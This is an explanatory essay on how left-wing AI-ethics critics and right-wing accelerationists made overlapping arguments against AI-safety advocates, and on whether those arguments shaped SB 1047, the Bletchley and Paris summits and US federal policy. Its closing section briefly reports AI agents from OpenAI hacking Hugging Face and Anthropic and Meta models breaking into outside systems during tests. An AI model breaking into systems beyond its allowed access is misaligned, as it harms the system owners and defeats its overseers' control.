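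The charge of secrecy was partly fair. Horizon listed its fellows on its website. But Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff members, and when he later emailed it to people, he asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the document was not final.

Left-wing outlets took up the story first. The progressive network The Young Turks (TYT, 2023) covered it in a ten-minute segment the day it appeared. Naked Capitalism complained in *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) that the story wasn't getting the attention it deserved.

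Conservatives responded nearly as quickly. The Daily Caller News Foundation retold the story and described Open Philanthropy as "left-wing", a label Raji would not have expected. On 14 October The New American, the magazine of the John Birch Society, published *Big-money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* (Miguel, 2023), which said that wealthy companies were stoking fear of AI to get laws that suited them.

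Miguel quoted Raji on licensing in The New American but overstated her argument. In Politico, Raji had worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could help lock in the big companies' advantages. Miguel wrote that she "contends" Open Philanthropy wants licensing because it would lock in those advantages. This turned a concern about the policy's effects into an accusation about its supporters' motives, as Sacks did with Anthropic two years later.

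The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* drew on another critic Bordelon had quoted, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, who had told him that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". The Examiner then took the same approach to journalism in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, which reported that EA-linked donors were paying reporters' salaries at Bloomberg, Time, the Guardian and elsewhere.

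This is a documented case of conservatives borrowing words from Raji and Venkatasubramanian, by way of a newspaper. Nothing in it suggests that Raji or Venkatasubramanian had any contact with them.

### Nirit Weiss-Blatt's totals

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who wrote a book on the public backlash against technology companies, comes closest to being a go-between. She is the source of Sacks's $1 billion figure.

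She published an early total at the end of 2023 in *2023*, a Techdirt review of what she called the year of AI panic. She added up grants that EA organisations had disclosed on their websites and volunteers had gathered in public databases, and found about half a billion dollars since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, Bankman-Fried's Future Fund and a smaller EA fund. She left out grants for work on fairness, privacy or jobs, so the total is meant to cover only existential risk.

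That is a reasonable way to measure how much a few donors gave, and anyone can check it. The billion-dollar figure is less reliable. In a post on X preserved in *Test Information Space*, a public collection of bookmarks, Weiss-Blatt explained that her totals of $500 million and, later, $883 million had omitted $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it raised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. But nearly all of that $665 million was cryptocurrency that Buterin gave the institute, so it shows what the institute received, not what it spent. Weiss-Blatt had also written in 2023 that Musk supplied nearly 90% of the institute's funds, although Torres had already named Buterin as its main funder in Truthdig that June.

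Weiss-Blatt concluded that the AI safety groups are "not a grassroots movement" but a top-down one. Adelstein, the student who defends effective altruism, told Roytburg that Weiss-Blatt's map shows hundreds of separate bodies that use similar language without necessarily coordinating. Both descriptions can be true, since groups that share donors can still disagree about many things. Weiss-Blatt has described an exception, the protest group Stop AI, whose members are volunteers with hardly any money.

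Sacks is her most powerful reader, but she has others. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a former admirer of effective altruism, responded to the first total by calculating that half a billion dollars spent on malaria could have saved 100,000 lives. His objection follows EA's own way of thinking and has no connection with deregulation.

Weiss-Blatt came closest to the TESCREAL critique in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*. She drew on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who argued that effective altruism had always talked to the public about global poverty and to committed members about a "transhumanist agenda" that came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Weiss-Blatt supported this with old forum posts, including one from 2013 in which Yudkowsky wrote that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only as a way of bringing people to "the actual plot". She then used this account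 of EA's transhumanist roots, which is much like the one Gebru and Torres give, to argue against AI regulation, including licensing, limits on open-source models and criminal liability for developers.

The posts show that several prominent people wanted to keep quiet about AI in public, but they don't prove her claim that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors. Some effective altruists in the same posts felt uneasy about the tactic, and a 2019 guide among them told members to avoid it by mentioning a range of causes.

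Weiss-Blatt is hard to place politically. Her attacks on doomers please accelerationists, and *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, her review of a 2026 documentary, ends with a warning about China. In it she also rejected the claim that nobody regulates AI, quoting Lina Khan, Biden's head of the Federal Trade Commission, and listing antitrust, civil-rights and labour law among the rules that already apply. That list would not appeal to much of the tech right. She also criticised Karen Hao, a journalist whom many of the ethics scholars admire, because a key figure for water use in Hao's book was wrong by a factor of 4,500. She seems to oppose panic about technology, whichever side it comes from.

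Since then the right has developed the funding story without much help from the left. By April 2026, critics were accusing safety donors of promoting rules to favour Anthropic (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic replied that AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny. By then Sacks had started his own AI super PAC. In August, Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) shifted the focus from Moskovitz to the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares could bring well over $100 billion into philanthropy once the companies go public.

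### Capture, hype, distraction and "cult"

The table gives some early or prominent examples of each shared argument. They are not necessarily the first.

| Argument | On the left | On the right | What each side wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or concentrated funding | Gebru, 2022; Venkatasubramanian, October 2023 | Andreessen, June 2023; Sacks, November 2025 | Left: disclosure, and a hearing for other experts. Right: for people to discount the warnings |
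| Regulatory capture | Raji, October 2023 | Andreessen, June 2023 | Left: rules on present harms instead of licences. Right: few rules or none |
| Hype | Vinsel, 2021; Bender and Hanna | Sacks, 2025 | Left: scepticism about what companies sell. Right: policy that doesn't assume AGI |
| Distraction | Gebru, Bender and colleagues, March 2023 | Krishnan, 2025 | Left: attention to workers and minorities. Right: attention to growth and competition |
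| Cult or religion | A blogger, 2009; Torres, June 2023 | Andreessen, June 2023 | Left: rejection of the posthuman future. Right: rejection of the fear |
| Eugenics | Gebru and Torres, 2023 | No prominent example | Left: an end to building AGI |

The right probably didn't borrow its argument about regulatory capture from the left, since Andreessen made it four months before Raji did. He took "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had described the pattern in 1983, and free-market economists have commonly suspected regulators of serving big firms for decades. Raji's support was still useful to conservatives, because an argument against licensing sounds less self-interested from a Berkeley researcher than from a venture capitalist.

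The two sides also disagree about what the companies gain from talk of extinction. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, compares AI firms with tobacco firms and argues that such talk helped the industry get voluntary rules in America and a weaker AI Act in Europe. Sacks thinks it produced a frenzy of regulation. Since he reached the opposite conclusion about its main effect, he is unlikely to have simply copied the left's argument.

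The left criticized AI hype years before the right did. *AI’s False Gods* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues that fears about AGI have done as much as anything to speed up the industry. Two months later Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, reported that Sacks and the AI researcher Andrew Ng were calling AGI "overhyped". GPT-5 is a more obvious source for their view than AI Now. OpenAI had just released the model, which disappointed people who expected a breakthrough, and much of Silicon Valley changed its tone in the same month.

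Tegmark drew the opposite conclusion from that change. Sam Altman had begun calling AGI an unhelpful term, and Tegmark told Goldman that this was a way to avoid regulation while still building AGI. Critics have therefore accused AI companies of dodging regulation both by talking about superintelligence and by refusing to. Either tactic could work, so whether a company talks about superintelligence is weak evidence of its motives.

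The left's and right's wording matched most closely in the distraction claim. After GPT-5 appeared, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful" notion and was "now effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, replied that GPT-5 was a modest step from OpenAI's previous model but a very large one from GPT-4, and that one botched launch could not rule out AGI within a few years. He was right, and AI's progress since then has made Krishnan's remark look worse.

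But "distraction" is an ordinary word, and Krishnan gave no sign of meaning what Whittaker means by it. Whittaker wants politicians to look at low-wage workers. A likelier influence on Krishnan is a business complaint. Christopher Symons, a scientist at a digital health company, told Goldman that people who promote AGI draw resources away from applications that would help society sooner.

The shared use of "cult" is the weakest evidence of borrowing, because people have applied the word to this circle for so long. The blogger who mocked James Hughes in 2009 was already writing about a "robot cult". Pinker called effective altruism "cultish", and Techdirt filed Weiss-Blatt's 2023 article under a joke department name about a cult funding AI doomerism. Torres and Andreessen both compared their opponents to a religion in June 2023, but Andreessen mocked the belief in an apocalypse, while Torres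 mocked the hope of salvation. Torres wrote in Truthdig that transhumanists expect a heaven they will build themselves, resurrection for people who have had their bodies frozen, and an all-knowing AGI in place of God.

### A badge for Andreessen, and no eugenics

"TESCREAL" is the easiest term to trace because it is distinctive. Andreessen must have got it from critics of the ideologies it names. According to Torres, his Twitter profile listed "TESCREAList" beside "AI accelerationist". He adopted the word without any of the argument behind it, much as some Americans proudly call themselves "deplorables".

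Accelerationists seem not to have used the eugenics argument. It would be a strange choice, because if they attacked Yudkowsky as an heir of Galton, they would be open to the same criticism. That criticism applies to anyone who hopes that technology will produce a superior successor to human beings, and Verdon, who founded e/acc, has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence.

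Weiss-Blatt came closest to the left's argument about eugenics. She reprinted a 2014 conversation in which an EA communications specialist listed subjects that might put newcomers off, including eugenics, cryonics, polyamory and insect suffering. But she used the list to show that effective altruists were hiding their odder interests, not to argue that their ideas descend from the eugenics movement.

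On elitism, the left and the right accuse effective altruists of nearly opposite faults. Torres complains that longtermists neglect poor people now in favour of digital people in the far future. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), an essay first published in the magazine Compact, objects that effective altruists give a stranger half a world away the same moral claim as your own daughter. Many left-wing critics would count concern for that stranger in effective altruism's favour. Both complaints are about people who calculate from a great distance, but accepting the second gives a reader no reason to accept the first.

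### Joe Allen's separate road

Joe Allen, the right-wing writer whose ideas most resemble the TESCREAL genealogy, favours restraint on AI. He covers transhumanism for Bannon's programme *War Room* and wrote *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* (2023). He regards transhumanism as a rival religion whose believers want to merge people with machines and build something like a digital god, and Torres makes almost the same comparison.

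Allen probably did not take his argument from Torres. He was already writing about transhumanism for Bannon's audience in 2021, two years before Gebru and Torres had the acronym TESCREAL. Religious conservatives have long had their own reasons to distrust people who want to remake humanity, and a Christian can object to building a god without drawing on the history of British eugenics. Gebru and Torres are most concerned about racism, class prejudice and concentrated power, while Allen's concerns are the soul and what a human being is.

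They still arrive at similar policies. Allen wants people to refuse the technology and governments to restrain it, which puts him closer to Torres than to Andreessen, although he and Andreessen both supported Trump. His readers could well accept a limit on superintelligence because they think badly of the people building it. This resemblance can't explain why the tech right attacks doomers, since Allen would restrain the tech right too.

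### The White House and "AI as Normal Technology"

A third kind of sceptic might have influenced the administration. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published on 15 April 2025, that people should think of AI as they think of electricity or the internet, not as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Their argument does not depend on TESCREAL, and they are not accelerationists.

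Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on how technologies spread. Researchers improve a model's abilities, companies turn the model into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws then adapt. Each stage has delays, most of which a more capable model can't remove. American air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems this causes are well known. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's benefits and harms will come mainly from its deployment, so governments will have many chances to intervene and should worry less about how fast the models improve. They also think that people can keep control of AI systems without first solving alignment. Catastrophic-risk advocates would dispute that claim more than any other in the essay.

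An official who wanted a respectable reason to dismiss AGI could have cited this essay, but no White House figure seems to have done so. Krishnan argued from a disappointing model, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject that reasoning. They expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities keep growing quickly, so how good a new model is doesn't count as evidence for or against their view. In their newsletter, now also called AI as Normal Technology, they called it "strange" that interest in their essay had jumped after GPT-5.

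They also denied telling anyone there was "nothing to see here". They expect profound effects on work and want institutions to prepare for harms that nobody can predict. They were also drafting a joint statement with the *AI 2027* forecasters about what the two groups agree on. An administration that used their essay to justify doing nothing would have misread it.

### What left-wing critics have said about the resemblance

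Left-wing critics seem to have written little about conservatives using arguments like theirs. Torres came closest in late 2023, after OpenAI's board had fired and then reinstated Altman. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres described an imaginary map of ideologies five feet across, with accelerationism and effective altruism about an inch apart and AI ethics about three feet from both. Torres called the quarrel between accelerationists and effective altruists a "family dispute".

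If that is right, the accelerationists didn't need to borrow from the left, because they already knew effective altruism well enough to parody its name. This explanation fits Verdon, who says the two movements agree on quite a few things, and it fits Andreessen reasonably well. It doesn't fit the John Birch Society, which has no interest in settling the galaxy and whose magazine had quoted Raji several weeks earlier.

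Some people on the right would also see the ethics scholars as further from them politically than the doomers are. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, that doomers are "more at home on the political right" than on the left. He thinks progressive AI ethicists hate technology companies too much to believe those companies could be about to do something important. Ball is sceptical of regulation and knows the left's case against the doomers, but he would rather argue with the doomers.

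## Did the two criticisms together change policy between 2023 and 2025?

The two criticisms together probably changed policy a little in California and hardly at all in Washington. When California legislators passed a bill on catastrophic AI risk in 2024, a prominent Democrat in Congress opposed it, arguing that such risks distract from AI's present harms, and the governor vetoed it. The Trump administration had its own reasons for throwing out Biden's AI policy in 2025, and it also discarded what the AI ethics scholars had won.

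The evidence for the distraction claim is mostly weak, but the claim can still persuade officials such as governors. Officials explain their decisions in letters, speeches and veto messages, so anyone can check whether they used it. It is harder to judge whether the claim changed the outcome, because an official who already has good reasons for a decision may add another for appearances.

### The RAND grant and the Christiano appointment

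Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for American industry, began setting up an AI Safety Institute. On 14 December the leaders of the House Science Committee, the Republican Frank Lucas and the Democrat Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST's director about how the institute would fund research. Two subcommittee leaders from each party also signed, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023).

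A planned grant had alarmed the lawmakers. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that NIST told committee staff on 2 November that it meant to fund AI safety research at two outside groups, apparently without a competition or public notice. NIST then failed to mention the plan at a public session on 17 November and at a congressional briefing on 11 December. The committee's spokeswoman would not confirm that RAND was one of the two groups, but the lawmakers' footnotes cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of research that had not gone through academic peer review.

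Neither complaint is the distraction claim, since a congressman who wanted NIST to spend its whole budget on catastrophic risk could still object to a grant that nobody else could apply for. Left-wing critics may have influenced the committee indirectly, because Politico's October article on Open Philanthropy's grants quoted several of them and could have made the committee more suspicious of RAND. But oversight committees often write letters about undisclosed grants, and this one would probably have done so even if nobody had heard of effective altruism.

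The signers didn't turn against the institute either. Ten weeks later two of them, the Democrat Haley Stevens and the Republican Jay Obernolte, asked for an extra $10 million to establish it, and Lofgren joined them (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). So did Ted Lieu, who had signed the statement on extinction. Two senators from each party had already made the same request in January (Nextgov, *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research*, 2024). Schumer later announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million for the institute.

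The next dispute was over Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback, who was in line for a senior post at the institute. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST employees were outraged because they feared his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the agency's objectivity. Some had allegedly threatened to resign. Their objection is much closer to Gebru and Torres's argument than any of the committee's reported complaints, since the employees supposedly objected to his ideology rather than his research.

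The claim of a revolt against Christiano's appointment is also poorly supported. VentureBeat relied on two anonymous sources, and a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* called the story controversial. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Biden's order required work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, still appointed him head of AI safety in April, so any revolt failed.

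### SB 1047

California was a harder test because its proposal would have bound companies by law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train and some expensive modifications of them. Developers would have had to test whether a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone create a new pathogen or shut down a power grid, and take reasonable steps to prevent it. They would also have needed the ability to turn off models they directly controlled, and would have had to submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

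Lofgren, who represents San Jose, made the distraction claim outright in a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and said it largely ignored demonstrable ones. Five days earlier, the chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz (2024), Marc Andreessen's firm, had sent Wiener fourteen pages of objections. The table compares the two letters.

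| Subject | Lofgren | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms | The bill neglects discrimination, misinformation, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs | No objection |
| Need for the bill | Little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties | Existing law already forbids making bioweapons and large cyberattacks |
| Standards | NIST's guidance does not exist yet | Auditors have no standard benchmarks |
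| Open models | Developers liable for other people's misuse will stop releasing them | State guidelines could only add to their burdens |
| Shutdown | Nobody will build a product on a model that its developer can switch off | Hackers could exploit the switch |
| Departures | Companies may leave California or withhold models, as Meta did in Europe | The same, with the same example |
| Start-ups | They would lose free access to advanced models | The thresholds would soon catch them, and officers could face perjury charges over risk statements |
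| Constitution | No objection | The bill burdens interstate commerce |
| Foreign rivals | A general worry about American competitiveness | Chinese companies are catching up fast |

Apart from the first row, Lofgren's letter is largely a shorter version of the investors' case. Both letters cite the same news story about Meta. KQED reported that AI proponents had rallied Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Nancy Pelosi to help kill the bill, which suggests Lofgren was in contact with them as well as in agreement. None of this shows that a lobbyist drafted her letter. By August, anyone following the bill would have heard most of these objections.

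She did not need the industry for the present-harm argument, and she doesn't seem to have taken it from the TESCREAL critique either. Her footnote on the lack of evidence for mass casualties cites a paper on open models led by Sayash Kapoor, who later co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. So the research that most supported the letter's distraction claim came from a critic who belongs to neither camp.

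CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, publicised her letter two days after she sent it, including the passage on hypothetical risks. For business, a Democrat who wanted California to do more about discrimination was a more useful critic of the bill than Andreessen Horowitz, which had not asked for that. Raji had been useful to conservatives who opposed licensing for the same reason.

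In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener listed nine other bills before the legislature that year, on subjects including sexual deepfakes, election deception, watermarks and automated decisions. He explained that Congress likes to pass one large package on a subject, whereas California's legislature takes bills one at a time and does not expect any of them to solve everything. About 30 of the session's more than 50 AI bills were still under consideration. He added that several of the companies fighting SB 1047 were also fighting some or all of the others.

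That is a good answer to Lofgren, because if legislators are already working on thirty other AI bills, killing this catastrophe bill does nothing for victims of deepfakes. Wiener also corrected her on the shutdown rule, saying it applied only to models still in the developer's possession, and the Los Angeles Times described the bill the same way. His claim that "Terminator" scenarios were not the bill's focus was less convincing. Many of its supporters did worry about losing control of AI, although the dangers he named, such as pathogens and attacks on banks, could arise without that happening.

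Some groups with present grievances against AI disagreed with Lofgren and supported SB 1047. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, lists among its supporters the service workers' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the food workers' union UFCW, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the National Organization for Women. Lovely (2024) reported in *One of California's most influential unions weighs in on AI safety bill* that the National Organization for Women told the governor California's standards would "change the world". NAVA (2024), an association of voice actors, joined other organisations in asking him to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill requiring companies to disclose what data they train on. Voice actors have an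 immediate complaint, because AI companies can copy their voices, and NAVA evidently did not think a law about catastrophes would make that complaint harder to address.

Newsom signed AB 2013 and vetoed SB 1047. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because a smaller, specialised model might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

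He did not go as far as saying that concern about catastrophic risk distracts from current harms. He mentioned that legislators had sent him other bills on current risks, such as misinformation and threats to privacy, and that he had signed more than a dozen. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

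Lofgren's letter seems to have reached Newsom's office, or somebody who wrote for it. She had said she supported regulation "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and the same eight words appear in his veto message. Lofgren was referring to risks like discrimination and misinformation, but Newsom used the words to praise the AI Safety Institute's work on national security, which is much closer to what SB 1047 was about.

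Newsom would probably have vetoed SB 1047 without her. He begins his veto message by boasting that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and many of the industry's investors and developers opposed the bill. Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Khanna, Lofgren and two other House Democrats asked him to veto it, a step that Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* describes as rare for a state bill. Free-market groups attacked it for different reasons, complaining in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* that it wrote the precautionary principle into law.

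A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which also deals with catastrophic risk. Anyone who thought such bills distract from present harms should have opposed both. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish their plans. Senator Scott Wiener's office says he added that requirement after a report on frontier models from a working group that Newsom had convened when he vetoed SB 1047. The burden on companies, and the evidence for imposing it, therefore seem to have mattered more to Newsom than which harms the bill addressed.

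The distraction claim may still have made the veto easier. Siding with Andreessen against the unions would have looked bad for a Democratic governor, but Lofgren's support made it look better. She commended the veto the same day, saying that regulation should rest on "empirical data" and come from Congress (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024)). Wiener's office pointed out that Congress was paralysed, which left the companies with no binding restrictions.

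The ethics scholars got little in return. AB 2930, the bill on Wiener's list that would have done the most about discrimination, failed at the end of the same session. It would have required developers and users of automated decision tools to assess the tools' effects.

### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to complain about it. The signatories included Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute, Britain's Trades Union Congress and the American union federation AFL-CIO. They called the summit a "closed door event" that was "overly focused on speculation" about existential risks (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They wanted governments to discuss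 people fired by algorithms or unfairly profiled for loans, and small businesses and artists being squeezed out by a few large companies.

The signatories made the distraction claim with an unusual concession, that dealing with these harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". They wanted governments to address these harms first and include more people in the discussions, not to ignore catastrophic risks. The governments' final declaration used some of the language they wanted. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but Fortune (2023) noted that it also mentioned human rights, fairness, bias and privacy.

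France hosted the next full summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and renamed it from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Action Summit. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy, dismissed existential risk as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The Bletchley summit had commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, but the Paris organisers moved discussion of it to a back room. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who had expected Paris to continue Bletchley's work, admitted in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that he and many colleagues had underestimated how far politics had shifted.

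The French had two motives for focusing on AI's present harms rather than distant ones. They may have sincerely cared more about present harms, but addressing distant ones would also have been expensive for French companies. Some of what they said resembled the civil-society letter. Bouverot, for example, opened the summit by warning that AI's environmental course was unsustainable, as Milmo (2025) reported in *‘Engine of inequality’*. But Macron also used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had warned the previous summer that France would have to convince other countries that it wasn't simply protecting its own would-be AI champions.

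Vance had no interest in the civil-society version. He told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said that when a huge company asks for safety rules, leaders should ask whether the rules are for the public's benefit or the company's. Vance combined this argument, which is Andreessen's bootlegger argument, with Andreessen's worry about censorship. He mocked the idea that governments should police "so-called misinformation", one of the harms that Lofgren had accused SB 1047 of neglecting.

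At the Paris AI Summit, Vance promised American workers "a seat at the table", which the unions had asked for before Bletchley. He also said that AI would never replace human beings. At the end, he acknowledged that not every safety concern should be dismissed, according to the full transcript by lmmx (2025), *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*.

People who had wanted the summits to focus on present harms did badly in Paris too. Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of those harms "notably muted". He cites a *Times* report that the Americans had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. America then refused to sign, and many people at the summit suspected that the statement's language on diversity and inclusivity was part of the reason. Britain refused because it found the text too vague on global governance and national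 security. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit*, written by an attendee, said that governments had missed their chance to address the inequality AI was causing between countries.

Kak and Myers West, who head the AI Now Institute, which had signed the letter against Bletchley, did not welcome the outcome in Paris. They wrote that talk of a race concentrates power in a few firms and hides what AI is for, which they described as "surveillance, control, and job replacement". They had argued for years that doomers distracted governments from such questions, but governments still didn't discuss them much in Paris, where the doomers were sidelined.

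Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, was more pleased. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), he called existential risk a distraction from "real and urgent" dangers. His examples were amateurs making chemical or biological weapons, disinformation, and new kinds of cyberattack. Catastrophic-risk advocates also warn about the first and third. He wanted to get rid of the fear of AI escaping human control, but he wanted government testing of advanced models to continue.

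Soon after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. People who feared AI-made bioweapons therefore still had an agency working on the problem, but MacCarthy worried that it might neglect algorithmic bias. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, praised both Vance's speech and the institute's new name as a move away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

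Vance would have taken the same position at the Paris summit without the distraction claim, because he didn't use it. It is less certain that France would have. Its commission on AI had called existential risk hypothetical in early 2024, well before Trump's election, and the complaints about Bletchley gave French officials a respectable reason to widen the agenda. But the wish to attract investment would probably have been enough to lead France to the same position, and investment was the most successful part of the French plan.

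### The Trump administration's reversal

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The order had addressed concerns of both groups by requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government and directing federal agencies to deal with discrimination, privacy and the treatment of workers. Three days later, Trump issued his own order, which called for an action plan and for AI free of "ideological bias".

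The distraction claim isn't needed to explain the repeal of Biden's order. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal it, on the grounds that it hindered AI innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The second complaint targeted the order's civil-rights provisions, which the ethics scholars wanted to keep. Republicans rejected the scholars' agenda and the catastrophic-risk advocates' agenda together, as parts of one Democratic policy.

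The AI Safety Institute nearly disappeared by accident. In February the administration planned large layoffs of federal employees still on probation, which included most of the institute's staff because the institute was so new. Fortune (2025) reported that the cuts might end the institute. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, said eliminating it would do nothing for American competitiveness. Her organisation works mainly on the rights of people alive today, but she was defending the agency that had hired Christiano.

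The institute survived, but in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", by which he meant cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, whereas for Lofgren the phrase had meant discrimination and misinformation.

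In the action plan it published in July, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The ethics scholars care about all three subjects, and two were on Lofgren's list of neglected harms. In the same plan, the administration called for research on how to understand and control AI systems, tests of the most capable models for national-security risks, and tighter checks on people ordering synthetic DNA.

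This result is strange if you expected attention to move from distant harms to present ones. The advocates suffered serious losses, including the reporting rules and the word "safety", but officials kept working on the kinds of misuse the advocates feared. The ethics scholars lost the vocabulary of their field. The one prominent White House remark that sounds like the left's argument came in August, after the plan was out, when Krishnan called imminent AGI a "distraction".

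### The election, China and the lobbyists

The election best explains the reversal of 2025. Early in 2024, members of both parties were asking for money for the AI Safety Institute. A year later, under a new president, it was at risk. If Kamala Harris had won, she would have had no reason to repeal an order from her own administration. But the election can't explain the French commission's views, or why Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 five weeks before the vote. A Harris administration might have kept the institute and still resisted binding rules, as Newsom did.

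Competition with China figured in all the American arguments and made any rule that slowed companies down seem harder to justify, but the timing makes it an awkward explanation for the change in policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek shocked investors with a cheap and capable model in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions its success as a sign of how fast China was advancing. But Trump revoked Biden's order on the day the model came out, and his party had promised to do so six months earlier. Fear of China also isn't clearly a reason to do less safety work. Chinese experts in Paris were calling for cooperation on AI risks, and American officials who fear Chinese hackers have good reason to test what American models can do.

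Lobbying is the most convincing explanation for what happened in California, where companies and investors publicly fought SB 1047 and persuaded influential Democrats to help them, although the legislature still passed it. Lobbying is a poor explanation for the threat to the AI Safety Institute. According to Fortune, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had all signed up to work with the institute, and Musk's companies xAI and Tesla were the notable exceptions. Musk was leading the drive to cut federal staff at the time, but he had also signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development, so it is hard to present the layoffs as a victory for accelerationists.

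Large companies had more to gain from a light-touch action plan and from the attempt in Congress that summer to block state AI laws. Left-wing arguments about present harms did not help the tech right block those laws, because many of them addressed those same harms.

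## What did each side say when extinction warnings went mainstream in September 2026?

In September 2026, a resignation from Anthropic brought warnings of human extinction to a mass audience. Within days of each other, and sometimes in similar words, critics on the left and the right told that audience to disregard the warnings. They disagreed about who gained from the warnings and what governments should do, and there is no sign that they worked together.

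### Coxon resigns

That summer, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta had admitted that their models had also broken into outside systems during tests. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI for more than two years before joining Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This was "not a marketing stunt", he wrote. Two days later, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million.

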